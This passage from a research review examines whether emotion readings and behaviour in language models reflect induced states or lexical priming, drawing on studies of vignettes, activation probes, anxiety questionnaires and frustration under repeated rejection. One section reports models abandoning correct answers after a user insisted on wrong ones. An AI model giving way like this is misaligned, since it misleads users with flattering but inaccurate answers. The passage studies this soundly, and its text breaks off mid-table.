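Keeman concludes that the emotion lies in the situation, not the vocabulary. The results mostly support this for naming the emotion, but not for detecting it. VADER, a fixed list of rated words, separated the emotional texts from their neutral partners nearly as well as a neural network that reads words in context. The words that produced this separation included "wrong" (ten occurrences) and "death" and "died" (eight each). None of these names an emotion, but lexical priming predicts that they would affect a model.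 The untrained word list reached 0.69, so a classifier trained on the vignettes could well do better.

The classifier's 5.2 percent accuracy, about 10 of the 192 vignettes, is below the 14.3 percent expected from random guessing among seven classes because it labelled almost everything as disgust. This shows that it can't identify these emotions, but the vocabulary may still contain clues to them, since a tool trained on Reddit comments has never learned which details go with which emotion in third-person stories. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used what appears to be the same classifier, which agreed with the intended emotion on 27 of 60 passages, or 45 percent. It was right on 14 of 15 passages about basic emotions such as happiness and anger, but on only 13 of 45 about subtler ones. Jeong attributes this to the seven classes being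 too coarse. That can't explain all of Keeman's result, because the classifier reached 82.5 percent on the eight emotions when the texts used emotion words.

The moderate vignettes are useful for testing whether a measure tracks the degree of emotion. The classifier's average probability that a text was emotional was 0.44 for the strong vignettes, 0.29 for the moderate ones and 0.24 for the neutral texts. Activation readings could be tested for the same ordering. If the moderate versions kept most of the strong versions' charged words, those words would be a less likely explanation for that ordering. Keeman presents *AIPsy-Affect* as a resource and reports no new activation results from it, leaving this test to others.

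One person designed all the vignettes in both studies, judged their intensity, and wrote or supervised their neutral partners. Neither study had a panel of readers confirm that the grief vignettes convey grief and that the neutral texts convey little emotion. Keeman names the missing panel as a limitation and plans a replication with several clinicians. A single author may also reuse details, as Claude did with slack jaws and sweaty palms, and a probe could learn those details as easily as it learns emotion.

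### Reading a story and writing one

Keeman's models read texts that someone else had written. Other researchers derive emotion directions from activations recorded while the model writes, and the two methods can give different directions. Jeong compared them in small models, using 20 emotions. In the reading method, the experimenter records the activation at the last token of the passage the model reads. In the writing method, the model writes a story about an emotion and the experimenter records the activation halfway through.

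Jeong measured the average cosine similarity between the 20 directions, where a lower value means the emotions are easier to tell apart. Writing gave lower values than reading in all seven comparisons. In the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the average was 0.357 for writing and 0.665 for reading. The gap was smallest in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.633 against 0.668. Jeong reports an enormous effect size for SmolLM2, but it was calculated by recomputing the average with one text left out each time, and those averages barely differ from one another. The comparison also used ten stories per emotion for writing but only three passages for reading.

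Lexical priming may explain part of the advantage. When a prompt names the emotion, as in Jeong's example "write a sad story", the word "sad" remains in the model's context while it writes, and the model can use more words like it. Directions built from such texts could be easier to tell apart because the texts contain more emotion words. Anthropic's method falls between the two, because Claude was told not to use the emotion word when writing the stories and then read them back.

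Jeong also compared layers in SmolLM2. A quarter of the way through the model, the emotion directions were almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.960. Halfway through, the average was 0.357. Jeong attributes the early similarity to features of individual tokens. This fits Keeman's finding that models detect emotion before they can tell which one it is, but it also fits the suspicion that early layers mostly register what kind of vocabulary a text uses.

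A second study by Jeong (2026), *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared the arrangement of 21 emotions in 12 small models. For each model, Jeong measured the similarity between every pair of emotion directions, such as gloomy and sad, and then correlated the rankings of these pairs between models. A correlation of 1 means that two models order the pairs identically, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. When the models read passages, the rankings were similar across the instruct versions of five model families, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92.

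However, all of these models processed the same passages. If the arrangement of emotions reflects which words the passages share, it would be similar across models whether or not they have emotion-like states. A static embedding of the passages would show how much of the similarity comes from shared words.

Within a single model, reading and writing agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B. This may not mean that a model represents emotions differently when it reads and when it writes, because the two procedures also differed in other ways, including the layer, the token position and the baseline that Jeong subtracted. When Jeong kept the writing method and changed eight such settings together, the results before and after correlated at only 0.019 in Mistral and 0.033 in Llama. Storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory also changed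 the arrangement, with correlations of 0.215 and 0.527 between the two versions. These comparisons cover just two models and don't show which of the eight settings matters most.

With the bereavement prompt, the model reads the user's message and then writes a reply, and a sadness direction built from one activity may work poorly for the other. An experimenter who tries several directions and reports the one that rises most after "heartbroken" could make almost any prompt look effective. Choosing the method in advance and showing that the result holds with both kinds of direction would prevent this.

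### Activations are not choices

Keeman's and Jeong's reading experiments measured activations, and sometimes the label a model gave to a text. No model in these experiments read a vignette and then made an unrelated decision, such as choosing between the sure 50 dollars and the coin flip. Even if a static-embedding test ruled out simple word associations for Keeman's vignettes, the result would apply only to how the model reads sadness, and the kitchen-table vignette might still leave the choice unchanged.

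Jeong's second study includes two models that arrange emotions in nearly the same way but behave very differently under pressure, which is one reason not to infer behaviour from activations. When a user insisted five times on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned its correct answer in 8 of 10 scenarios, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 2. Their arrangements of the 21 emotions correlated at 0.81, about average for the models in the study. Jeong concludes that the difference in behaviour arises somewhere other than in the emotion directions. This is only one pair of models, and giving way to a persistent user isn't an emotional response. Keeman lists tests of behaviour among the intended uses of his 480 texts. The matched pairs would suit such tests well, since an experimenter could ask the same coin-flip question after the emptied college fund and after the healthy one.

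## Prompts that differ by only a word or a number

Keeman's matched texts keep the characters and setting the same but still change the words that describe the event, such as "thrown" and "sorted". Sofroniew and colleagues ran stricter comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They changed a single number or word in some prompts, and in others described two people with different emotions and mentioned both again later. They compared the emotion readings token by token and layer by layer.

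### The dose of a painkiller

One template reads "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". Tylenol is a brand of paracetamol, which can kill in large doses. The researchers replaced X with amounts from safe to dangerous and took the fear reading at the colon after "Assistant", about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The reading rose with the dose, although the prompts were otherwise identical. Another template varied the number of hours someone had gone without food, and the reading rose with that number too.

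They followed a second version of the prompt through the layers, in which the user writes "I feel really great right now", reports having taken either 1000 or 8000 mg, says the pain has gone and asks for help getting more. At the token that differs ("1" or "8"), the early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers the "terrified" reading was higher for the 8000 mg prompt, and the gap was large at the colon just before the reply.

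The cheerful wording makes this a harder test, because "Great" appears in both versions and a lexicon would give them the same pleasant score. The user expresses relief, so the "terrified" reading can't be a copy of the user's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues think it reflects the model's assessment of the situation.

A plain sum of word associations could produce a difference between the two prompts, but only a fixed one, because everything the prompts share cancels out:

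score(8000) − score(1000) = (w₈ − w₁) · v / (n × |v|)

Here w₈ and w₁ are the vectors for the two digits, v is the fear direction and n is the number of tokens. Because the formula has no term for Tylenol, the same swap in a prompt of the same length about walking 1000 or 8000 steps would have to raise the fear score by the same amount. An experimenter can check this by subtracting the change in the walking prompts from the change in the Tylenol prompts. If the fear score rises by 0.06 between the doses and by 0.01 between the step counts, the remaining 0.05 depends on the combination of number and drug, which a plain sum can't represent.

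But combinations have associations too. People who write about taking 8000 mg of Tylenol are usually describing an overdose, so a model could link that amount of that drug to hospitals and panic without working out that this user is in danger. Another pair of prompts, with the same drug and amount in both, would help here. "I took 8000 mg of Tylenol over the last eight days" describes 1000 mg a day, while "over the last eight hours" describes an emergency.

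Passing that test would show that the model recognises danger, but not that the prompt has induced a state of fear. A pharmacist who read the message would recognise the danger too, without being terrified.

### The same passage after "hard" or "good"

In another pair, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been either "really hard lately" or "really good lately". The prompts are otherwise identical. The couple are throwing a big anniversary party the next day with close friends and live music, and the user asks what to do.

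At the word "hard" or "good", the happiness reading differed most between the two prompts in the early layers. On the shared sentence about the party, the difference almost disappeared in the early layers but was still substantial in the late layers. The late-layer gap was widest at "throwing", and a small gap remained through the rest of the passage. At the colon, the happiness reading was much higher in the "good" prompt than in the "hard" prompt.

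This shows that late layers carry earlier context into text that is the same in both prompts. It's weaker evidence against lexical priming than the dosage test, because "hard" and "good" have emotional associations and the digits "1" and "8" have almost none. The late layers would look much the same if the word "hard" lowered the happiness reading on every later token through learned association.

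Using "hard" in a literal sense could separate these explanations. For example, the user could write that they and their partner have been laying a patio and that the ground has been really hard lately, or really good lately, followed by the same sentence about the party. If the word itself primes the model, the gap in happiness should be nearly the same as in the marriage prompt. If the late layers represent how the couple are getting on, the gap should mostly disappear.

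### Negation and two people with different feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared prompts in which users say they are feeling an emotion with prompts in which they say they are not. At the emotion word itself, early layers gave similar positive readings for both. By the late layers, the reading had dropped to nearly zero for "not feeling" but stayed strongly positive for "feeling". The two versions differed in early layers at "now", the last word of the user's statement, but only in later layers at the colon.

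In a plain sum, the word "not" would have to cancel the emotion word by having the opposite associations. There is a limit to how far this can work. Because Anthropic subtracted the average across all emotions from each direction, the 171 directions add up to zero, and the later step that removes confounds doesn't change that. If "not" adds a fixed vector n to the activation, then

n · v₁ + n · v₂ + … + n · v₁₇₁ = 0

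A "not" that lowers the readings for some emotions must therefore raise the readings for others, and can't cancel "happy", "sad" and all the other emotion words at once. It could still lower the readings for a few emotions, so this evidence is stronger when the test covers more emotions.

The last of these tests used 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a further statement mentions both people again. An example is "Tom is furious but Anna is calm. I'm driving him to the airport and meeting her for lunch." At each emotion word, the reading for that emotion was high from the early layers onwards. At the later mention of each person, such as "her", the reading for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low.

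"Furious" and "calm" both come before "her", so an unweighted sum of the preceding words would raise both readings. The model has to connect "her" to Anna and Anna to "calm". It could do this with a fairly shallow rule, such as looking up the adjective next to the name, but that rule still depends on word order, which a bag of words ignores.

The result also makes it less clear that a reading measures the model's own state. The calm reading at "her" reflects the description of Anna. A high sadness reading at "I am heartbroken" in the bereavement message could likewise reflect the user's grief without any change in the model's state.

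### From the words nearby to the meaning in context

These results are evidence that the readings mostly reflect the tone of nearby words in early layers and the meaning in context in later layers. The colon and the word "her" have no emotional tone, so their readings in early layers are low or alike across prompts. In later layers, the reading depends on who felt what, whether a "not" came earlier and how large the dose was. Sofroniew and colleagues call the representations in the early-middle layers "sensory" and those in the middle-late layers "action", because the later ones relate to the text the model is about to produce.

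An experimenter can use this to detect priming. If "heartbroken" had only a local effect, the sadness reading should be high in the early layers at that word and gone by the late layers at the colon. A reading that appears only in the late layers at the colon is harder to attribute to any one word, although late layers can carry forward a word's associations as well as its meaning.

The depth at which this happens may differ between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated parts of the Anthropic work on two open models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. The valence of their emotion directions correlated with the reference ratings at 0.83 and 0.76, so both models represented how pleasant an emotion is. Gemma did so in its early layers, while Apertus built up the representation gradually through its late layers. An experimenter who copies Anthropic's choice of layer, two thirds of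 the way through the model, may therefore be measuring a different stage of processing in another model.

### The token before the reply

The prompts above mostly evoke similar emotions in the user and the assistant. To separate them, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure it's nothing to worry about. In another, a user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Each prompt ends with "What do you think?"

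They took one reading at the full stop before that question and one at the colon after "Assistant". Across prompts and emotions, the two readings had a correlation of only 0.11. The "loving" reading rose from the first position to the second in every prompt, including the one where the user calls the assistant's last response useless. If the user's vocabulary fixed the reading from then on, the two readings should agree much better.

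On these eight prompts, readings at the colon predicted the reply, measured over its first 20 tokens, better than readings at the full stop ending the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). The colon readings therefore account for about 76 percent of the variation (the squared correlation), and the full-stop readings for about 35 percent.

The correlation of 0.87 may make the colon look more informative than it is. It is calculated across many emotions, so it could be high because some emotions, such as "loving", are high at the colon and in the reply whatever the user wrote. That would reflect the assistant's usual manner rather than its reaction to a particular message. A stricter analysis would test, for each emotion separately, whether the prompts with the highest readings at the colon also have the highest readings in the reply, though eight prompts are too few to do this well.

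A model could also reply kindly to a sad message because it has learned to associate the two kinds of text. The low correlation of 0.11 is evidence against the model simply echoing the user's words, but it can't show that an internal state connects the message to the reply.

### The same tests on Llama

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the Anthropic study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same 171 emotions and as many stories as the original. The replication includes the numerical prompts but not the tests with "hard" and "good", negation or two people. Hong took readings at the 21st of the model's 32 layers.

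Hong first gave the model 12 short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a message about a dog that has died. The intended emotion had the highest of 12 readings in 9 of the 12 scenarios, and its average rank was 1.33, where 1 is the best possible.

The numerical test measured fear, happiness, sadness and calm in each of six templates, giving 24 trends. Hong predicted whether each reading would rise or fall as the number grew, then measured the trend with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the readings, not their size. The trend had the predicted sign in 19 of the 24 cases and was strong (an absolute value above 0.7) in 20, so at least one strong trend went against the prediction.

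If each sign were a coin flip, 19 or more out of 24 would come up about 0.3 percent of the time. This figure overstates the evidence, because the four emotions within a template aren't independent. If a larger dose makes the activation less pleasant in general, fear and sadness will rise while happiness and calm fall, and one change will count as four successes. The 24 signs come from only six templates, and the probability of a result holding in all six by chance is 1 in 64.

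A rank correlation can also be perfect when the change is tiny, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Hong's graphs make the size hard to judge because they label the readings as cosine similarities, which can only lie between −1 and 1, but the values run from −1.5 to 2.0. Hong attributes the wide range to the size of Llama's activations. A cosine divides by that size, so the graphs probably show unscaled projections. Using projections shouldn't change most of the signs, but it could change the order of the readings where activations vary in size between prompts.

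Despite these problems, the replication is useful because anyone can rerun it on an open model. It suggests that sensitivity to quantities in context isn't peculiar to Claude. It doesn't include a harmless frame like the step counts, so it can't show how much of the trend comes from large numbers in general. A template set can address this by including some templates where a larger number is better news, such as months of savings left. In those templates, a general link between large numbers and alarm would push the fear reading up as the number grows, when it should fall.

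### The search for a lasting state

People who have had terrible news stay sad while they read something cheerful. If emotion induction had a similarly lasting effect on a language model, some internal feature should stay raised for the rest of the conversation, including at tokens unrelated to the news. The readings described above instead follow whatever emotion is relevant at each token.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker shows it. They had a model write dialogues, each with a preamble describing how one character feels. They then trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt, using the activations during that character's turns, and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data, where chance accuracy is 6.7 percent.

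| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 82.6% |

Lexical priming could account for much of these figures, even though they look like evidence for a persistent state. The instructions required the preambles to state the character's real emotion explicitly, so the word "desperate" might still be in the model's context during the dialogue. The classifier could then rely on information that attention retrieves from that word.

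In most of the conditions, the dialogue itself could also give the emotion away, because the model that wrote it had been told what the character was supposed to feel. The neutral-topic condition avoids this by using existing, emotionally neutral dialogues, with only the preamble written by the model. Classifier accuracy is by far the lowest in this condition, at 38.6 percent, but it is still much better than chance, so the activations do carry something from the preamble into unrelated talk. We can't tell from the accuracy alone whether that is a state or a remembered word.

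The probe then failed on a large collection of natural documents. The highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content, and the scores were very low overall. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data. If a lasting, character-specific emotional state exists, they think the model represents it either nonlinearly, which their probes would miss, or implicitly, in stored information that attention can look up when needed.

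In a related experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which they chose the two speakers' emotions independently, then built separate directions for the emotion of the current speaker and that of the other speaker. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so the model represents the two emotions separately. But the directions weren't specific to the user or the assistant, since they also applied when the researchers replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no direction reserved for the assistant's own emotion, though they could not rule one out.

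This weakens the idea that the bereavement message induces a lasting mood that affects everything after it, but it doesn't rule out an induced state. A state that drives several measurements has to be active only where a measurement depends on it, not at every token. A model could rebuild the same representation of sadness at each of those points by attending to the earlier message, and that representation could shape both the tone of the reply and the coin-flip choice.

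Measuring sadness at the colon after the bereavement message does not show whether the sadness is still active when the model chooses between the sure 50 dollars and the coin flip, so the experimenter has to take another reading at the last token before the choice. If that reading is back to its neutral level and the choice has still shifted, that sadness direction is unlikely to have shifted it at that token.

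An emotional state that the model rebuilds from earlier text is harder to distinguish from lexical priming than a lasting mood would be, because the rebuilt state and priming both depend on attention to the same earlier tokens. Replies that stay gloomy for ten turns could come from repeated recall of a death described in the prompt or from repeated exposure to the word "heartbroken", so the persistence is poor evidence for either.

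### Emotional words without an emotional situation

All the prompts so far change the situation while keeping the vocabulary nearly constant. The reverse control keeps the emotional vocabulary but removes the emotional situation, as in the broken record player example from the crossed design.

The cleanest version uses exactly the same words in a different order:

"On Sunday my mother died, but the car is fine. What should I do now?"

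"On Sunday the car died, but my mother is fine. What should I do now?"

A lexicon and an average of static embeddings both give these two prompts identical scores, so any difference in a model's sadness reading must come from the arrangement of the words. A third prompt, in which the car "stopped" instead, measures what the word "died" contributes. If the readings were 0.50 when the mother died, 0.15 when the car died and 0.10 when the car stopped, the word would account for 0.05 and the arrangement for 0.35.

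A model could still tell the first two apart from the common phrase "mother died". "The car my mother loved died on Sunday" is a stricter test, because "mother" is closer to "died" than "car" is. A model that relied on which words occur near each other would tend to treat the sentence as describing a bereavement.

Such pairs are hard to write in large numbers, so experimenters may prefer a control that works for any prompt. The table shows four such controls applied to the bereavement message.

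| Control | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | "Put these words in alphabetical order: heartbroken, mother, crying, died, Sunday." | The list hints at a story |
| Shuffled text | "stop Sunday I heartbroken my and on crying died I can't mother am" | The model may unscramble it |
| Quoted text | A request to translate the message into French | Someone in the text is still grieving |
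| Negation | "My mother didn't die on Sunday. I'm not heartbroken and I'm not crying." | Denying an emotion can imply it |

Shuffling the words is the most mechanical of these methods, so it is the easiest to apply to hundreds of prompts. A drop in the sadness reading after shuffling would show that word order matters. No drop would be ambiguous, because a capable model may reconstruct the original sentence, particularly a short one. Using longer texts and shuffling words across several messages would make reconstruction less likely.

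Quoted text raises a different problem, because Anthropic's directions respond to the emotions of any character, including fictional ones. When Sofroniew and colleagues ran some of their probes over transcripts from Claude's training tasks, most of the strong activations came from text the model was reading in the prompt or from an emotional tone that the task called for, such as a role-play. The sadness reading should therefore be high inside the quotation whether or not the model reacts to it. The readings at the colon and at the later choice are the informative ones, because the translation task gives no reason for sadness there.

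Negation is the control that Sofroniew and colleagues came closest to running, and their other results show why it's unreliable. They built directions from dialogues in which a character feels one emotion but displays another. The resulting "anger" direction was most active when people who might well be angry said things like "I am not angry." These directions had little similarity to the ordinary emotion directions. When they steered the model with the desperation version, a character with a failing marriage replied, "I'm not desperate. I'm just a little down."

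A model may represent a denied emotion as something more specific than the absence of that emotion. If a user writes "I'm not heartbroken" about a mother who didn't die, the message is strange, and a change in the model's later choices could come from inferring that the user may be hiding grief rather than from the word "heartbroken". Negating a fact, as in "the tests were negative and nobody is ill", avoids some of this problem because it doesn't deny a feeling.

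Ordinary documents provide some indirect evidence about what emotion words do by themselves. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) took the 20 documents with the highest readings for each of 171 emotions, 3,420 in all. Only 148 contained the emotion word, and that word was the strongest token in just 9 of those (6.1 percent). A direction that mainly detected its own word would have peaked on that word far more often.

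This does not show that the directions track emotional situations, because many of the peaks in the same study came from structural features of the documents, and the paper reports its count of these as a minimum. Random directions produced some of the same peaks, so the pattern is partly a general property of extreme readings on that collection. The 6.1 percent figure also covers only the emotion's own name, not associated words such as "crying", which a reverse control would keep.

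All of these comparisons measure activations, not choices. The dosage prompts would suit a test of choices well because their vocabulary is nearly identical. If the larger dose raised the fear reading and also made the model more cautious about money, priming by individual emotional words would be a poor explanation, although the model could still be inferring something about the user's medical bills.

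## Behaviour after emotional prompts and after failure described in neutral words

The matched prompts show what a model represents, but most claims about induced emotion are about how it behaves afterwards. Questionnaires are a simple way to measure behaviour, and two related studies gave models anxiety questionnaires written for people.

### Anxiety questionnaires

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, tested twelve models on 21 items such as "I feel agonized over my problems", with answer options ranging from "almost never" to "almost always". They repeated each item with the options in all 24 possible orders and with the item reworded, and kept the six models whose answers stayed fairly stable.

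To induce anxiety, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about 100 words on something that made them feel anxious. For the neutral condition, the two models wrote about a fact they knew, such as the invention of the chocolate chip cookie. The researchers then put one of these texts, with the request that had produced it, before each questionnaire item. All six models scored higher after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. But the request asked about feeling anxious, so the prompt named the emotion as well as describing it.

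They also tested whether the anxious texts made models more prejudiced. One question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber, and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information to say. Compared with no text, anxious and neutral texts increased biased answers by about the same amount, with log-odds coefficients of 0.62 and 0.71. A neutral text, such as a paragraph about cookies, therefore roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer.

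Their claim that more anxiety leads to more bias is based on another coefficient in the same regression. Higher questionnaire scores after a text also predicted more biased answers, but the coefficient was only 0.08 per unit. If a unit is one point on the four-point answer scale, the largest possible difference of three points would add 0.24, a third of the effect of a neutral text.

The test also counts an answer as biased if the model names either person, including the grandson, so it partly measures how willing a model is to guess. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that asking for a fact may have made the later questions seem like a test of knowledge, which would explain why the neutral texts had such a large effect.

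In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a different questionnaire, with 20 items about the present moment such as "I am tense" and "I am worried". Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. They sent each item in a separate request, after a first-person account, about 300 words long, of a traumatic experience. The five accounts described events such as a car accident, a natural disaster and an attack by a stranger.

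Without an account, GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which in a person would indicate little or no anxiety. After the accounts it averaged 67.8, ranging from 61.6 for the car accident to 77.2 for the military story. Its average answer rose from about 1.5 to 3.4 on the four-point scale. When a mindfulness exercise followed the account, the total fell to about 45. (The researchers report 44.4, but the 25 scores in their table average 45.3.)

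A neutral text produced less anxiety than any of the trauma accounts and reduced anxiety less than any of the exercises, so extra text alone can't explain the results. But the neutral text lacks both the traumatic event and the vocabulary that goes with it, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Vocabulary is a particular problem here because the questionnaire uses many of the same words as the emotional prompts. *How disentangled sense of agency and sense of ownership can interact with different emotional events on stress feelings*, a study of stress in people, lists the 20 items in English, worded slightly differently from those that Ben-Zion and colleagues quote. Ten items describe pleasant states, with words such as "calm", "safe", "peaceful" and "relaxed". The others include "tense", "frightened" and "upset". A mindfulness exercise is almost certain to contain words like "calm"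 and "relaxed", and an account of an ambush is likely to mention fear. Word associations alone would therefore make a model agree with "I feel frightened" after the ambush and "I feel calm" after the exercise.

Keeman's terror scenarios would test the event without the emotion words, while scrambled sentences would keep the words but remove the event. Neither control would show whether GPT-4 was rating the narrator's state instead of its own. The accounts and the items are both in the first person, so when GPT-4 reads "I am tense" straight after someone's description of being ambushed, it could rate the statement as true of the narrator. The instructions asked about its "current state", but the narrator is a far more obvious referent for "I" than the model. Retelling each account in the third person would leave most of the vocabulary unchanged, so a large drop in the score would suggest that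 GPT-4 had been answering for the narrator.

### Words that leak into unrelated answers

Lexical priming predicts that a frightening story can affect unrelated tasks as well as related ones, such as an anxiety questionnaire. In 2024 Gonen and colleagues described semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt changes unrelated output. For example, a prompt might say that Tom's favourite colour is yellow and ask the model to invent a job for him. If the model makes him a taxi driver or a lemon farmer more often than it does without the colour in the prompt, "yellow" has leaked into the answer.

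Researchers can measure leakage with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the word. They convert both answers into vectors and check which is more similar in meaning to the word. The leak rate is

leak rate = (pairs in which the answer after the word is closer to it + half of the ties) / all pairs

If the word has no effect, the rate should be about 50 percent. With 100 pairs, chance would move it by about 5 points in either direction, so a rate of 68 percent would be strong evidence of leakage.

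Leakage is the most direct behavioural support for lexical priming, because the meaning of the prompt gives the model no reason to change its answer. An experimenter could test for leakage of emotional words by mentioning the record *Can't Stop Crying* in a message and then asking the model to name a new boat. If the names became more mournful, the words would be the likely cause, since nobody in the message is sad. The bereavement message would be a less clean test, because a model might choose a gentle name out of tact. The leak rate measures only the words of the answer, so a model that suggests mournful boat names might still treat the coin flip as before.

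*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar effect with whole themes. A model reads an evocative passage on a theme such as an Arctic expedition or a volcanic eruption, goes through two turns of neutral technical material and then does a creative task such as inventing a product name. In the control condition, it instead starts with a dry technical text, for example on the dimensions of shipping containers. Another language model judges how strongly the theme has influenced the answer.

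Across 17 models, the priming scores fell in a narrow, moderate range, which suggests that themes can still influence a model's output after a short interruption, although here too the earlier passage remains in the model's context. The scores aren't a good estimate of lexical priming because Qin and colleagues asked the judge to look for thematic influence beyond repeated keywords. The evocative and technical texts also differ in style, so a livelier product name could reflect the livelier writing rather than the Arctic theme.

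### Which outcomes priming can reach

An outcome is more exposed to priming when the possible answers differ in emotional tone or when the question shares words with the induction. The table ranks the common outcomes from most to least exposed.

| Outcome | Example | How emotional words could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Word recall and word completion | Recalling ten words from an emotional list | The answers are themselves words with an emotional tone |
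| Emotion questionnaire | Rating "I am tense" | The items describe the feelings in the prompt |
| Free text about feelings or memories | Inventing a childhood memory | Emotional words can carry over into the text |
| Interpretation of an ambiguous situation | Finishing a story that could end well or badly | Earlier words can favour the gloomy ending |
| Factual answer on another subject | A medical exam question | Few of the possible answers have an emotional tone |
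| Numerical or coded choice on another subject | The sure 50 dollars or the coin flip | Only through the words that describe the options |

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* used the first four kinds of outcome to test how well different methods induce an emotion in a model. With every kind of emotional prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the intended emotion from a list 100 percent of the time. This is unsurprising because the prompts included explicit instructions to express that emotion.

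Results on the word completion and recall tests, scored by distance from the target emotion (lower is better), were more varied. With only an instruction to express the emotion, the distance was 0.59. Adding example texts in which people describe their feelings, or combining such descriptions into one paragraph, reduced it to about 0.50. Adverbs such as "intensely" strengthened the tone of the model's writing but left the word scores almost unchanged. This pattern would be expected if the scores depend on how much emotional text the prompt contains. But examples also make the request clearer and might induce a stronger state, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

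A choice between two money options, A and B, is much less exposed to lexical priming, though not completely safe. If the model's reply to the bereavement message includes "I'm so sorry for your loss" and the gamble is described as one in which the player could "lose" 20 dollars, the earlier "loss" may make the bad outcome stand out. An experimenter can reduce this risk by describing the gamble in numbers ("50 percent: 120; 50 percent: 0") and swapping the labels A and B in half of the runs.

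Accuracy on standard tests is also little exposed to lexical priming. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* added one-sentence emotional statements before questions in six areas, including school mathematics, medicine and social situations, and tested three open models with 14 billion parameters or more. The average changes were small. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions hardly changed, while the effects on social questions varied more.

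On the medical questions, replacing "I am sad" with "I am very sad" or "I am extremely sad" made only a modest difference. To check that the results didn't depend on sentences written by GPT-4o, four graduate students wrote their own for 250 questions. The pattern was the same on the 219 questions that could be scored.

The small average could hide changes in individual answers. If a fearful sentence corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten right answers wrong, the model's accuracy stays the same. In the same study, a small program trained to choose the emotion for each question improved accuracy more reliably than using any single emotion throughout, which suggests the sentences have some effect that depends on the question. A better test of emotion induction would count how many individual answers changed.

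The lack of a large effect is also weak evidence about whether the prompts induced an emotional state. A sad person can still do arithmetic, and a model in a sadness-like state might too. Lexical priming doesn't predict much change either, because "sad" is not associated with any particular number. The larger variation on social questions fits both explanations, since those questions are about people and their feelings.

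### Failure without emotional words

Experimenters can avoid emotional words in the prompt by giving the model an experience that would frustrate a person. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, did this by repeatedly rejecting models' answers. In one puzzle, the model must make exactly 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. The puzzle has no solution, although the model is told that it has one. After each attempt, the user replies with something like "No, that's not right. Try again." In other conversations, the user rejects answers to ordinary requests in the same way, whether or not the answers are good.

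The study covered nine models from seven families, with 4,000 responses from each. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each response for frustration from 0 to 10, and its ratings correlated at 0.79 with those of a second model. Claude had to quote explicitly emotional language and was told not to count spending a long time or making repeated attempts, so the score measures wording.

Google's Gemma models had by far the highest scores. On puzzles with seven rejections, more than 70 percent of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1 percent for any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. One of its replies included the sentence "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem."

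The rejections matter more than the puzzle's difficulty. When Soligo and colleagues replaced the rejections with replies such as "Continue" and "Okay", average frustration stayed flat, at about 1.7 for the puzzles and 0.2 for ordinary requests, even though the model was still failing at an impossible task.

The rejections aren't entirely neutral in wording, because "wrong" is mildly negative. It was also one of the words that helped a simple word list separate Keeman's emotional scenarios from their neutral partners. Reading it seven times could prime a model to give gloomy replies. The "Continue" control removes both the word and the rejection, so it can't separate their effects. An experimenter could fix this by having the user reply with only a 0 or a 1, explaining at the start that 1 means correct, and reversing the digits' meanings in half of the conversations. The same digit would then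 mean success for one group and failure for the other, and no difference between the groups could come from the word "wrong".

Priming by words in the user's messages also does not easily explain why models respond so differently to the same messages. Soligo and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, and found that the three base models expressed distress at broadly similar rates. Instruction tuning increased these expressions in Gemma and reduced them in Qwen and OLMo. So this training strongly affects whether failure leads to distressed language. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether that language reflects an internal state, role play or learned patterns of how frustrated people write.

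Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, ran a follow-up on Gemma 3 27B with several measurements at once. The settings included puzzles, ordinary requests, an opponent that kept dismissing the answers and changing its demands, and a distressed user in a crisis who never rejected the answers. Each setting had 12 scenarios and a matched control with the same task and number of turns. They read the activations with probes for frustration and desperation, which follow the Anthropic method, and with a separate "welfare axis" meant to track how well things are going for the model relative to its goals.

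| Setting | Rejections | Judged frustration, 0 to 10 | Same, in the control | Measurements with their largest rise here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 | None |
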